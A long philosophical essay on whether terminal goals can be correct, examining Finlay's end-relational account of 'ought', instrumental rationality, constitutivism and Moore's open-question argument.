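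It is hard to imagine a conversation that would count against this theory, because it allows speakers to have in mind a particular end, an unspecified end, a pretended end or no end at all. Finlay concedes that he has shown only that we *could* use an end-relational "ought" to make moral claims, not that we do. People don't usually think they are talking about ends when they condemn torture. Finlay replies that we can be wrong about what we mean, because using a word competently takes only an intuitive grasp of its meaning.

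### Does one meaning require an end?

Finlay's theory supports the second step only if it defines "ought" without value words, covers every use of the word, and matches what people mean. Critics have questioned whether it meets each of these requirements.

Finlay's main evidence is that he can give "ought" one meaning in all its uses, but Angelika Kratzer also gives it a single meaning, and many linguists follow her, as Matthew Chrisman explains in his review of *Confusion of Tongues*. Roughly, they hold that something ought to be so if it is so in every possibility in a certain set, and that context determines the set. For a claim about the weather, the set might contain the most likely possibilities, and for a moral claim, the morally ideal ones.

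Finlay objects that "morally ideal" is itself a value term, and that "all" makes "ought" too much like "must". Finlay's *'Ought': Out of Order* also argues that linguists can do without the ranking of possibilities that Kratzer introduced. His point about "must" is fair. But a philosopher who believes in categorical imperatives won't mind that "morally ideal" is a value term, since she never expected to eliminate them. The fact that "ought" has one meaning therefore doesn't settle whether that meaning always includes an end.

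Contextualism is the view that what "ought" means depends partly on the context. Alex Worsnip, in *'Ought'-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial*, calls this a weak claim on its own, because it leaves open what the context has to supply. The context might supply an end in one conversation and, in another, a moral standard that holds whatever anyone's ends are. Finlay's (2020) *Reply to Worsnip, Dowell, and Koehn* responds to Worsnip's case for accepting contextualism without relativism. *Oughts and Ends* argues that we shouldn't add a second kind of "ought" if one kind explains everything we say. That is reasonable, but the argument depends heavily on whether the theory can explain claims about terminal goals.

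### Counting grass for its own sake

Grover ought to brush his teeth for the sake of his health, but we can also ask whether he ought to preserve his health. If he ought to preserve it for its own sake, there is no further end to supply. Finlay suggests supplying the same end again, so that the claim becomes a tautology: "in order that Grover preserves his health, he ought to preserve his health". Finlay points out that people often use tautologies for a purpose, such as "It ain't over till it's over". Here the speaker's purpose is to demand that Grover care about his health.

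Chrisman objects that we can defend "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" in the same way. Given that Max counts blades of grass, the probability that he counts them is 1, so the claim is true. We can equally show that he ought *not* to count them, for the sake of not counting them. The difference between "ought" and "must" also disappears, because the probability is 1 for both. And if Max wonders whether he ought to live morally or look after his own wellbeing, he seems to be asking a real question, but on this theory it is trivially true that he ought to do each for its own sake.

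Finlay also explains "good" in terms of ends. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Confusion of Tongues* paraphrases his "good" as having properties that make a thing more likely to contribute to the ends that matter in the conversation. Since every outcome makes itself certain, this account implies that everything is good for its own sake, and Gregory reports that Finlay accepts this. If Finlay is right, we can't defend the idea that some terminal goals are correct by reading "this goal is correct" as "this goal is good for its own sake". That would be true of every goal, including counting grass and curing pneumonia, so it couldn't distinguish correct goals from incorrect ones.

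Finlay also offers some evidence from ordinary English. On his theory, nothing could be bad for its own sake, because nothing makes itself less likely, and he notes that people never use the phrase "bad for its own sake". But people do say that pain is bad *in itself*, and they seem to mean the opposite of what they mean when they say that pleasure is good for its own sake. The missing phrase may just be a quirk of idiom.

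His main reply to the triviality objection is that people assert such trivial truths only to press others to change their goals. On this account, we don't want Max to count grass, so we don't tell him that he ought to. Chrisman builds a further reply from Finlay's account of moral disagreement. When we reject the claim about grass, we may be rejecting a preference rather than a belief, and Max's question about morality and wellbeing may seem open only because we wrongly take such claims to be independent of any end. Chrisman isn't sure that this reply works.

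In *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008), Finlay argued that such a mistake needn't make our moral claims false. He compared moral judgments to judgments about motion. Someone who thinks that a cart is moving in an absolute sense is wrong about motion, but the cart may still be moving relative to the road. The comparison works much less well for terminal goals than for "Grover ought to brush his teeth", which remains informative once we add the end. Adding the end to "Grover ought to preserve his health" gives "Grover ought to preserve his health in order to preserve his health", which, unlike the claim that the cart is moving relative to the road, isn't worth knowing.

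Finlay also observes that we see no point in arguing with someone who denies that it is wrong to hurt people. He thinks this is because we implicitly recognise that the disagreement is only about attitudes. But we would also give up arguing with someone who denied that seven is odd, and we wouldn't conclude that arithmetic is a matter of attitude. The treatment of final value has remained contentious, and in 2020 Finlay answered challenges to it from Glen Koehn.

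Gregory's broader worry is that Finlay explains moral talk better than moral thought. If someone thinks hard and changes her mind about how she ought to live, we expect her to behave differently, even if she hasn't spoken to anyone. Finlay replies briefly that conversational effects have counterparts in thought, since people can think sarcastically. So perhaps the person who changes her mind is putting pressure on herself. But to do that she must already favour some end, and she may be trying to work out which end to favour.

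Finlay addressed a related objection in *Why Reasons Are Explanations* (2024). On his theory, a reason for doing something is an explanation of why it would be good to do it, and critics doubt that explanations can settle what to do. He suggests that a reason can guide someone towards an option even if she doesn't think of it as a reason. That could describe how she comes to notice an option, but it is less clear how it would help her choose between two terminal goals she has already noticed.

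### When several ends conflict

Evers's main objection concerns the weight of reasons. A theory of "ought" should explain why "You ought to do X" seems to imply that the reasons for doing X outweigh the reasons for doing anything else, and why the reverse also seems to hold.

Evers tries to build an explanation from Finlay's own ideas. In pool, the fact that chalk stops the cue from slipping is a reason to chalk the cue, because it explains why chalking makes you more likely to pocket the ball. A natural measure of a reason's weight is how likely it makes the end. Suppose you find a wallet, and your end is to feel happy. You might return it because that accords with your principles, or because the owner might reward you. If the first fact raises your probability of feeling happy to 0.80, and the second only to 0.55, the first is the stronger reason.

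Evers shows that with a single end, the strongest reasons always favour the action that Finlay's formula selects. This can fail with two ends. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you come across an injured stranger. If you leave now, you have a 95 per cent chance of keeping your promise. The stranger has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if you stay and almost none if you leave. Leaving is more likely to keep the promise than staying is to save the stranger, but you may well have a stronger reason to stay, because the stranger's life matters more.

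We could combine the two ends into one, but you can't both leave and stay. Or we could look for a further end that both actions serve, but Evers doubts that there always is one, or that it would always give the right weights. He concludes that the theory lacks a measure of how important each end is, which is the problem we had with Mira's w. "Important" is also a value word, so Finlay would need to define it in other terms. He could define it by people's preferences, but his formula for "ought" doesn't mention anyone's preferences. It still wouldn't follow from "you ought to stay" that you have most reason to stay.

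Finlay thinks people can choose between two ends by considering a further one. If Max is torn between his freedom and his moral obligations, he might ask which choice would make him happiest in the long run, which he would regret least, or which would spare his family the most suffering. None of these has to be the end he cares about most. But Finlay admits that this won't help someone who has only two ends. His example is Cepheus, who has to choose between saving his kingdom, Joppa, and saving his daughter, Andromeda. If Cepheus asks which he *ought* to save, Finlay's view implies that the question is unintelligible, and Finlay accepts this.

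Cepheus can still ask which he *will* save. Finlay argues that we need to be able to make such decisions anyway, for cases like Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally attractive piles of hay. The donkey has no reason to prefer either pile, but it needs to pick one. This shows that one can choose without first working out what one ought to do, but not that Cepheus is in the donkey's position. Unlike the donkey, he might fear that one of his choices would be a terrible mistake.

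Finlay says he hasn't proved that there is no "ought" beyond all ends, only that he can explain away the evidence for one. Evers, in his thesis *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, thinks that decisions with several ends cause real difficulties for the theory, but still judges it the best of its kind. He starts from the assumption that there are no objective facts about what we ought to do, so his verdict can't be used to support that assumption, which is close to what the position in three steps is meant to establish.

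### Is the definition free of value words?

Finlay's formula contains the word "likely", though not "ought" or "good". Some philosophers define probability as how confident a person *ought* to be, which would make his definition circular, since it would explain one "ought" with another. Finlay rejects that account of probability. Chrisman points out that the theory needs subjective likelihoods as well as objective chances, and doubts that our best science recognises subjective likelihoods as features of the world. This threatens Finlay's claim to have reduced "ought" to natural facts. It threatens the second step less, because that step requires only that "should" claims be about how well things serve ends, whatever sort of fact that is.

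Chrisman also questions whether probability is the right relation. Aristotle thought that helping the needy is part of living morally, not a cause of it in the way that penicillin causes a cure. People who live morally are likely to help the needy, and vice versa. But we ought to help the needy because we ought to live morally, not the other way round. Finlay allows that a means can be part of its end, but Chrisman doubts that probabilities can explain why one "ought" depends on the other but not the reverse.

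In *Finlay's Methodology* (2020), Janice Dowell argues that Finlay's reductions can't be correct if he intends them as analyses of what words mean. She thinks he could defend them better as discoveries. Chemists discovered that water is H2O without analysing the meaning of "water", and philosophers might similarly discover that facts about what we ought to do are facts about ends. Finlay replied to her the same year. If Dowell is right, defenders of the second step would have to restate it. A person could understand "cruelty is wrong" without having any end in mind, just as people understood "water" before they knew any chemistry, but defenders could still say that only facts about ends could make the claim true.

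Finlay's recent *Beyond Normativity* (2025) puts more emphasis on the person making the judgment. It distinguishes the descriptive content of a value claim from the motivated perspective of someone who makes or considers it. For example, two people can agree that lying damages trust while only one of them cares. Finlay uses this distinction to explain why some standards seem to have real authority and others seem merely formal. He also thinks the main schools of metaethics each go wrong by failing to separate the two.

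Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, separates facts from decisions in a different way. Timothy Williamson thinks that we know many truths about what we ought to do and that these truths don't depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane argues that even if this is so, knowing such a truth doesn't settle what to do. The same applies to Finlay's facts about ends and probabilities. Finlay would presumably agree, since he already distinguishes what Cepheus ought to do from what he will do. But if Clarke-Doane is right, a defender of correct terminal goals faces the same problem. Even if it were a fact that Cepheus ought to save his daughter, whatever his ends, he could know this and still have to decide whether to save her.

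## Does taking the means to one's ends rest on a value of its own?

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and correctly believes that he can do so only if he kills his rival. His belief is a true instrumental claim, and someone with the right information could check it. Most of us would still deny that he should kill his rival.

The dispute is over what "so he should" adds to the instrumental claim. If it means only that he ought to kill his rival *in order to stay in power*, it adds nothing, which is how Finlay treats Max and the crowd. But many people who doubt that terminal goals can be correct also think something is wrong with a ruler who keeps his goal and refuses to take the means. "You should take the means to your ends" is a "should" claim that doesn't name an end. If it is true, and isn't about what serves some further end, then the second step of the three-step position is false.

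Detachment is the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". In *Hypothetical Imperatives*, Richard Chappell (2010) compares two cases. If someone wants to torture children, we can conclude that he should seek help from "if you want to torture children, you should seek psychiatric help". "If you want to torture children, you should volunteer as a babysitter" may also be true, as a remark about opportunities, but we can't conclude that he should volunteer. We can accept this conditional and that he has the desire, but still hold that he shouldn't have it and so shouldn't take the means to satisfy it.

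Chappell thought hypothetical imperatives never allow detachment. Clayton, a reader of his post, pointed out that other conditionals don't always allow it either. Suppose Larry is most to blame for something, so you ought to fire him, and if you don't fire him, you ought to fire Moe. You won't fire Larry because he is your favourite. It doesn't follow that you ought to fire Moe, because you still ought to fire Larry. Chappell agreed. A failure of detachment therefore doesn't prove that a "should" is hypothetical.

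### A narrow rule and a wide one

Perhaps the ruler who refuses the means is only being incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what fits a person's attitudes from what she ought to do. Someone who intends to drink a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin acts coherently if she mixes the petrol with tonic, but she has no reason to drink the mixture.

Philosophers have stated the requirement of coherence in two ways. Let E mean that you intend a certain end, B that you believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, and M that you intend that means. Let R(…) mean that rationality requires what is in the brackets. The two rules are:

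Narrow scope: if E and B, then R(M)

Wide scope: R(if E and B, then M)

Under the narrow rule, the ruler must intend the killing as soon as he has the intention and the belief. If "rationality requires it" implies "he ought to", then he has given himself an obligation to plan a murder just by deciding to stay in power. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping.

John Broome and others prefer the wide rule because it leaves the ruler three ways to comply. He can intend the killing, revise his belief that it is necessary, or give up his intention to stay in power. The rule implies only that he ought to do one of these, not that he ought to intend the killing.

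But suppose he is too attached to power to give up the intention, and the evidence is too clear for him to drop the belief. Then he can comply with the wide rule only by intending the killing. If people ought to take any necessary means to doing what they ought to do, he ought to intend the killing after all.

A defender of the wide rule could escape the problem by rejecting the principle about necessary means, but this would involve them in another dispute. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate gives a separate reason to doubt the principle. Procrastinate ought to review a book and can't do so unless he accepts the commission. If he accepts, though, he almost certainly won't write the review, so they think he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that this gives Procrastinate two obligations he can't both meet, to write the review and to decline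 the commission.

We can also ask why anyone should care about being coherent. Michael Bratman thinks that coherence is part of governing oneself, and that we have a reason to govern ourselves for its own sake. Jonathan Way points to the effort people waste if they keep monitoring their progress towards a goal but refuse to take the means to it. On either account, the rule rests on a value. Way's value is compatible with the position in three steps, because "be coherent if you don't want to waste effort" is an instrumental claim. Bratman's value challenges that position, but a sceptic about correct terminal goals will ask why self-government is worth having for its own sake, just as she would ask about counting grass.

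Niko Kolodny doubts that coherence in itself gives us a reason to act. On his account, when we tell the ruler that he is being irrational, we are pointing out what he already thinks he has reason to do. The ruler may be wrong about that, so it doesn't follow that he ought to do it.

### The argument that the two imperatives stand or fall together

"You ought to exercise" may apply only to people who want to be healthy. But the rule behind it, that people ought to take the means to their ends, applies to the physician, the poisoner and the man who counts blades of grass. Christine Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that this rule is not a hypothetical imperative, because every rational being must take the means to the ends she wills. Thomas Hill calls it hypothetical because nobody can derive specific instructions from it without knowing a person's ends, but he agrees that any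 fully rational person would follow it and that its rationality doesn't depend on what human beings happen to desire.

Mark Schroeder points out that if categorical imperatives are hard to explain because they apply to every rational agent, whatever she is like, then the general rule that one should take the means to one's ends is just as hard to explain, because it also applies to every rational agent. This matters for people who accept hypothetical imperatives but find categorical ones mysterious. Schroeder credits the comparison to the philosopher Jean Hampton.

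Hampton (1998), in *The Authority of Reason*, argued against the view that all reasons depend on desires. Suppose a woman wants to pass an exam, knows she has to study, and doesn't. We would think she is making a mistake even if she had no desire to be efficient. The "ought" she ignores therefore seems to have an authority that doesn't come from her desires. Hampton concluded that naturalists can't reject categorical imperatives for having this kind of authority unless they reject the instrumental rule too.

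If Hampton is right, she has removed one objection to categorical imperatives, but she hasn't shown that any categorical imperative exists besides the rule about means. Someone could accept that rule and still reject "reduce suffering, whatever you want" for another reason, such as the lack of any argument for it. A sceptic could also reject both.

Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) makes the stronger claim that a person is required to take the means to her ends only if there are also ends she is required to have. The ruler's case makes this tempting, because if there is no reason for him to stay in power, it is hard to say what he does wrong by neglecting the means.

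*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends the opposite view, Kant's, that there could be instrumental reasons without moral ones. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, describes what he calls cleverness, which also counts against Korsgaard. A man who believes that his affair is a terrible mistake still blunders if he books a hotel and forgets to invent an excuse for being away. We can therefore assess how well he pursues an end he doesn't think is worth pursuing, but it doesn't follow that he *ought* to have invented the excuse, which is what Korsgaard and her opponents disagree about.

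In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Korsgaard replies to people who think the rule of taking the means to one's ends needs no defence because everyone follows it anyway. She first describes a woman who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives. The woman has the facts wrong, but her reasoning about what to do is fine. If people failed to take the means to their ends only through errors like this, "you really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what going would do for you. Korsgaard calls this a "hypothetical prediction" rather than a recommendation.

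### Can anyone break the rule?

In *Against All Reason*, Finlay agrees that a rule nobody could break wouldn't be a norm. But he thinks nobody can break the rule to take the means to one's ends, so he concludes that there is no instrumental norm. For something to be a norm of reason, he also requires that anyone who thinks about it be able to see that it is reasonable to expect people to comply.

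His first attempts to state the rule fail the second condition. Suppose the rule is that people ought to take the means to whatever they desire. Someone who longs for world peace may believe the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. She obviously needn't do this, but it would also be unreasonable to insist that she stop valuing peace. So Finlay replaces desiring an end with *intending* it, which involves a commitment to bring it about, and he lets people give up the intention. The rule becomes that if you intend an end and believe that some action is the necessary means, you ought either to intend the action or to stop intending the end.

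It seems reasonable to expect people to take the means to their ends, but Finlay thinks they can't fail to do so. He argues that to intend an end is to intend to do what brings it about, so someone who has stopped intending to do what she believes is necessary for an end has stopped intending that end.

Finlay tries to fill a gap in this argument. People can intend an action under one description and not under another. Suppose I turn on the light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that this will also startle the fish. I intend to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, although I do both with one flick of the switch. So perhaps I could intend to do "whatever is necessary to see the kitten" without intending to turn on the light. Finlay answers that to believe that light is the means is to believe that *light*, and not the startled fish, will let me see the kitten. If the switch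 were broken, I would look for a torch, but not for another way to startle the fish. He thinks planning around the light in this way just is intending to turn it on.

Korsgaard's example of someone who breaks the rule is a woman who decides to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay thinks she no longer intends to ride when she walks away. He says the same about a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. The smoker may have given up his resolution, switched to a new one ("this will be the last"), or deceived himself about what he is doing. Finlay can't imagine him smoking the cigarette while still intending never to smoke again.

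Finlay's descriptions are plausible, but it is hard to tell whether he has discovered something about smokers or decided how to use the word "intend". If the smoker has thrown out his ashtrays and tells a friend that he has given up, even while holding a cigarette, that is some evidence that he still intends to quit. Finlay also admits that we can intend things we aren't thinking about, as when someone in a rage forgets a resolution she hasn't abandoned. He suggests that her memory has failed or that she doesn't really have the intention at that moment, but neither answer seems decisive.

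Still, Finlay's view may be closer to his opponents' than it appears. Joseph Raz, who thinks people can break the rule, suggests that they may rarely have the opportunity. A new doctoral student knows that she won't get her degree unless she submits the final paperwork, but she doesn't need to form the intention to submit it until the time comes. Someone is clearly incoherent only if she believes she has to intend the means *now* and doesn't intend them.

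Another worry is about Finlay's condition that people must be able to violate a norm. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Donald Hubin (2001) describes a volunteer in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments who refuses to give a stranger an electric shock. The shocks were fake, so she couldn't have hurt anyone, but she was still following a norm against hurting people. Hubin thinks a norm is trivial when we tailor it to what people would do anyway. He compares this to the king in *The Little Prince* who checks his almanac before he commands the sun to set. Finlay's argument still works with this correction, because if he is right about intention, people who intend an end will intend what they believe is necessary for it, whether or not there is a rule.

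Finlay still has to explain why we talk as if there were an instrumental norm. He thinks that someone who says "if you want to see a modern defence of rationalism, you should read Korsgaard" is giving information about a means, not telling anyone to take it. When someone watching a crime documentary says that the murderer should have used a gun, she is judging his choice of weapon by his end, without sharing it. And when we call people irrational, we are often comparing a passing urge with their more stable desires. A footballer is irrational in this sense if he loses his temper and commits a foul that makes his team lose the match. So Finlay can deny that there is an instrumental norm and still accept most of what we say about irrational people. If he is right, the rule about means is not a counterexample to the second step.

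### An irrigation system without water

Chappell objects to this sort of view. On his account, "if you want E, you should do X" means roughly that, supposing E is a worthy goal, you should do X. The means gets its worth from the end, so if no end has any worth, no means does either. He therefore calls a view with only hypothetical imperatives nihilism, and compares it to an irrigation system without any water. People have since repeated the comparison in forum debates about whether science can explain "should". Before Chappell, Korsgaard claimed that without required ends there is no requirement to take the means. Hubin had also described, and rejected, a similar picture of law, in which basic rules give validity to the rules people derive from them.

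Someone who thinks that reasons depend on desires could answer that our desires give us reasons to pursue our ends. Boram, another reader of Chappell's post, suggested that desiring something gives you some reason to bring it about, perhaps because the biological function of desires is to get us to change the world. This reason might be very weak, and other reasons could easily outweigh it.

Chappell replied by comparing two principles. One is that if you desire something, you ought to bring it about. The other is that if the creature in front of you is sentient, you ought not to torture it. Both derive an "ought" from an ordinary fact, so it isn't clear why the first is less mysterious than the second. The first also implies that a sadist has some reason to torture people, which Chappell finds hard to believe. His reply seems right against anyone whose reason for accepting the first principle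 is that it looks scientifically respectable. Biology might explain why people pursue what they desire, but we would need a further argument to show that they have a reason to.

Hubin has a better answer, because he denies that ends need any worth to pass on. He sets out the problem as three claims that together imply that reason never recommends anything:

- reason recommends something only because it serves the agent's ends
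- ends can't give us reasons unless there are reasons for the ends
- reason can't assess ultimate ends in themselves

Hubin rejects the second, using an example from legal philosophy. A law is usually valid because lawmakers passed it in accordance with a more basic law, which may be valid because of a still more basic one. Hans Kelsen thought the most basic law had to be valid too, but could only say that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that the basic rule sets the test for validity in a legal system, so it makes no sense to ask whether the rule itself is valid. The rule plays this role because people accept it. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which people used to test whether other measurements in metres were correct.

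In Hubin's view, an agent's ultimate ends play the same role. Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she believes her mother will eventually back off, but her mother will do so only if Amelia stands up for herself. Hubin concludes that standing up for herself is rationally advisable, because by "rationally advisable" he means that an action promotes what the agent values in itself. Nobody needs to show that a healthy relationship is a rationally advisable end. The advice also isn't trivial, since Amelia isn't following it.

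Warren Quinn doubted that a mere psychological state could justify anything. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, without wanting to hear anything, and couldn't see how this disposition gave the man any reason to do it. Hubin replies that valuing something takes more than a disposition, since someone can always fall asleep in department meetings without valuing sleeping in them. But as Hubin recognises, we could suppose that the man also feels warmly about turning on radios and regrets missing one, and a critic could still ask whether he has a reason to turn them on. In Hubin's sense, he would have one if he valued turning them on for its own sake, because that is all Hubin means by having a reason.

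This view is consistent, but it has a drawback, which Hubin openly accepts. Calling an action rationally advisable for someone doesn't endorse it. If a person's fundamental values are those of the Nazi party, Hubin would urge him to act *against* his reasons in this sense. So Hubin effectively agrees with Chappell that the ends supply no value for the means to inherit, but he denies that instrumental advice needs any. That seems right for Mira's migraine, since she can use the results of the drug trial without first proving that avoiding pain is worthwhile. But Hubin's view doesn't settle whether she ought, full stop, to do what is rationally advisable, just as Hart's account of valid law doesn't settle whether anyone ought to obey it.

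### Achilles and the Tortoise

Another way to avoid a rule with its own authority would be to say that everyone *wants* to take the means to their ends. The rule would then be an ordinary hypothetical imperative. In 1997, Peter Railton and James Dreier both made an argument, taken from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which suggests that this can't work.

In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts two premises: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then adds a fourth, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must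 be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. This can go on forever, because the Tortoise treats every rule of inference as one more premise and never draws an inference.

Suppose Ben wants to catch a train and knows that he has to leave now, but isn't moved to leave. Giving him a second desire, to take the means to his ends, wouldn't help. He would know that leaving now is how to satisfy it, but a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it is exactly the combination that failed to move him before. A third desire, to act on the second, would fail for the same reason.

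Dreier concluded that the requirement to take the means to one's ends can't depend on a desire to comply with it, so in that sense it isn't hypothetical. Railton similarly concluded that people can't reason at all if they treat every principle as a further premise or goal to adopt. This supports Hampton's claim that the requirement's authority, if it has any, doesn't come from a desire.

But the regress is just as much a problem for someone who appeals to a command of reason. If we tell Ben that reason requires him to take the means to his ends, he can agree, accept that leaving now is the means, and still stay in his chair. He lacks the ability to act on his desires and beliefs, and we can't supply it by giving him another belief. This fits Finlay's view that taking the means is part of having an end, not a response to a norm.

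The argument also doesn't extend to moral rules. Dreier gives the instrumental rule a special status because somebody who can't take means to ends can't act on any reason. A person who doesn't care about suffering can still act on reasons, for example by planning, saving money or catching a train.

### Is the rule part of being an agent?

If nobody can act without taking means to ends, perhaps norms come from what acting is. Philosophers who try to derive norms this way are called constitutivists. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* explains the idea through Korsgaard's example of building a house. Building a house includes aiming to provide shelter, so someone who leaves holes in the roof is building badly by a standard he can't dismiss as somebody else's preference.

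Korsgaard thinks that conforming to both hypothetical and categorical imperatives is part of acting. In outline, her argument for the categorical imperative begins with the claim that when I decide what to do, I can't regard something outside my will as making the decision. So my will must follow a law of its own. If that law doesn't come from any other law, it can only require that I act on principles that could hold for everyone. On this argument, anyone who acts is already committed to the categorical imperative, without first having to accept that some goal is valuable.

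Korsgaard argues, in a passage Finlay quotes, that if I *always* let difficulty, dread or dullness derail me, I never really will an end. My desires take turns controlling what I do, and I don't exist as an agent. Finlay objects that I could then often ignore the rule to take the means to my ends, as people sometimes skip brushing their teeth, as long as I don't always ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, that one lapse doesn't put my agency at risk. A constitutivist might answer that each lapse still makes me a worse agent, just as a leak makes a house a worse house. But then we need to know why I should care about being a good agent.

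David Enoch asked this question in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose a chess player shows me that trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess. If I don't care about checkmate, I can say I'm playing "shmess", which is like chess but without that aim. To convince me that I should try for checkmate, she has to give me a reason to play chess rather than shmess. Similarly, if acting involves certain aims, I can ask why I should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does much the same things without those aims. Finlay asks a similar question, and notes that existentialists and Buddhists reject the kind of self that Korsgaard wants to preserve.

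Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that we can't step outside agency the way we can step outside chess. I can consider whether to play chess without playing it, but if I weigh the reasons for and against being an agent, I am already acting as one. Even someone who decides to end her life, and with it her agency, exercises her agency in deciding. So nobody can ask Enoch's question before taking on the aims of an agent.

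Enoch thinks that being unable to escape an activity doesn't give us a reason to do it well. If kidnappers forced a woman to play chess for the rest of her life, she still might have no reason to care about winning. Ferrero could reply that she can judge the game by her other ends, whereas nobody can judge agency without being an agent. That is fair, but it shows only that we can't give up certain aims while we deliberate, not that we would be mistaken to lack them.

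The reply also works only for aims that deliberation needs. Taking the means to one's ends is a good candidate, because without it Ben can't even leave the house. Acting on principles that could hold for everyone is a much weaker candidate. The ruler can weigh poison against a hired assassin, anticipate what his rival's allies will do and revise his plans without asking whether everyone could act as he does. Korsgaard would say that he is acting badly *as an agent*, like a man who builds a house with holes in the roof. But a carpenter who builds the front of a house for a film set isn't building badly, because he isn't trying to keep out the rain.

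Even if everyone who deliberates must take the means to their ends, this requirement doesn't favour one terminal goal over another. The man who counts blades of grass can meet it by marking off the lawn in squares so that he doesn't count any blade twice.

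## Can an end be made correct by defining "good" or "ought"?

If "good" means "pleasant", then pleasure is good by definition. Asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried, so nobody would need a further end to test pleasure against. A definition like this would give us a correct terminal goal without appealing to what people want.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument against such proposals. He also thought they had been very influential, and suggested in the chapter *Hedonism* that people have believed pleasure to be the only good almost entirely because it has seemed to be part of what the word "good" means.

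### Is pleasure good?

Moore set out his argument in the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. If "good" meant "pleasant", the question "is pleasure good?" would ask only whether pleasure is pleasant, and anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But people can understand the question and still be unsure of the answer. Philosophers call this the open-question argument, because knowing that something is pleasant leaves open whether it is good.

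Moore thought the argument worked against every definition. He applied it to a more complicated one, that good things are those we desire to desire. Suppose someone wishes she wanted fame more. She can sensibly wonder whether that wish is good, and she isn't wondering whether she desires to desire to desire to desire fame.

Moore concluded that "good", like "yellow", is too simple to define. A physicist can tell us which vibrations of light correspond to yellow, but those vibrations aren't what we mean by the word. Similarly, all good things might share some other property, but that wouldn't make it the meaning of "good". Moore called the mistake of thinking it would the naturalistic fallacy.

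Moore also considered what happens when two people define "good" differently. Suppose one says it means pleasure and the other says it means whatever people desire. The second might prove that people often desire things other than pleasure, but that is a result in psychology, and the first can accept it without changing his mind about what is good. They might instead be arguing about how most people use the word. Moore pointed out that this wouldn't settle what is good either, since it would be absurd to tell someone to act in a certain way because most people use a certain word for such actions.

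Moore still thought that some things are good in themselves, above all personal love and the appreciation of beauty, though he denied that anyone could give evidence for such claims. He held that to show we ought to do something, we need truths about both what it would cause and what is good in itself. Hempel similarly separated instrumental judgments from other value judgments, but he held that the others are neither true nor false.

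Moore's argument is therefore also awkward for the three-step position. "I know that lying would serve this end, but should I lie?" seems to be an open question whatever the end is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore himself at first defined "one ought to do X" as "X will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell objected that "one ought to do what will produce the most good" would then mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good, and Moore soon dropped the definition.

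Finlay could reply that the question about lying seems open because "should" leaves its end unstated, so we take the question to be about some end other than the one just mentioned. This is plausible when there are other ends to consider, but less so when someone has listed everything she cares about and still wonders whether she should care about it.

Charles Stevenson, who thought we use moral claims to express our attitudes and influence other people's, explained this differently. According to Franco, Stevenson thought that asking whether something is good is asking for influence. However much I know about a thing, I can still ask somebody to influence my attitude towards it, so the question stays open whatever description I'm given. If he is right, the fact that it stays open is not evidence for Moore's indefinable property.

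### Could pleasure be good in the way that water is H2O?

A definition can be correct without being obvious. If every correct analysis had to look trivial, we could never learn anything from one, so perhaps "good" means "pleasant" and we haven't noticed. W. D. Ross, who shared much of Moore's view, answered that an analysis usually comes to look trivial once we accept it. But even people who are convinced that only pleasure is good don't hear "pleasure is good" as mere repetition.

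Since the 1970s, Moore's critics have relied more on the kind of defence that Dowell recommended to Finlay, which treats an identity as a discovery. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts but refer to the same substance. Moore's argument would likewise show at most that "good" and "pleasant" express different concepts, so goodness could still be pleasantness.

Derek Parfit thought the comparison fails. On his account, our concept of water is the concept of whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. This leaves a gap, which H2O turned out to fill. He denied that our concept of goodness has a similar gap for pleasure to fill.

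Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested the comparison by imagining two worlds, ours and another, where different natural properties regulate what people call "good". If "good" worked like "water", someone here who called an action good and someone there who called it not good would be talking about different properties, so they wouldn't contradict each other. Most people intuitively think the two do disagree. A defender of the comparison can question that intuition. Philosophers haven't reached a consensus on Moore's argument.

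The comparison with water leaves open the possibility that pleasure is goodness, but anyone who uses it has given up the claim that pleasure is good by definition and now needs evidence that the two are identical. Chemists could find evidence that water is H2O because they already agreed on what water does. We would first have to agree on what goodness does, and a hedonist and a man who counts grass for its own sake may not agree about that.

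### Harris on well-being

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can tell us what to value. His central thesis, quoted in Skeptic Ink's *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), is that morality and values depend on conscious minds, and specifically on their ability to experience well-being and suffering. Because the laws of nature determine which experiences are possible and what leads to them, he reasoned, moral questions have right and wrong answers that science could find in principle, if not always in practice. The landscape of his title is the space of possible experiences, with the greatest well-being at its peaks and the worst suffering in its valleys.

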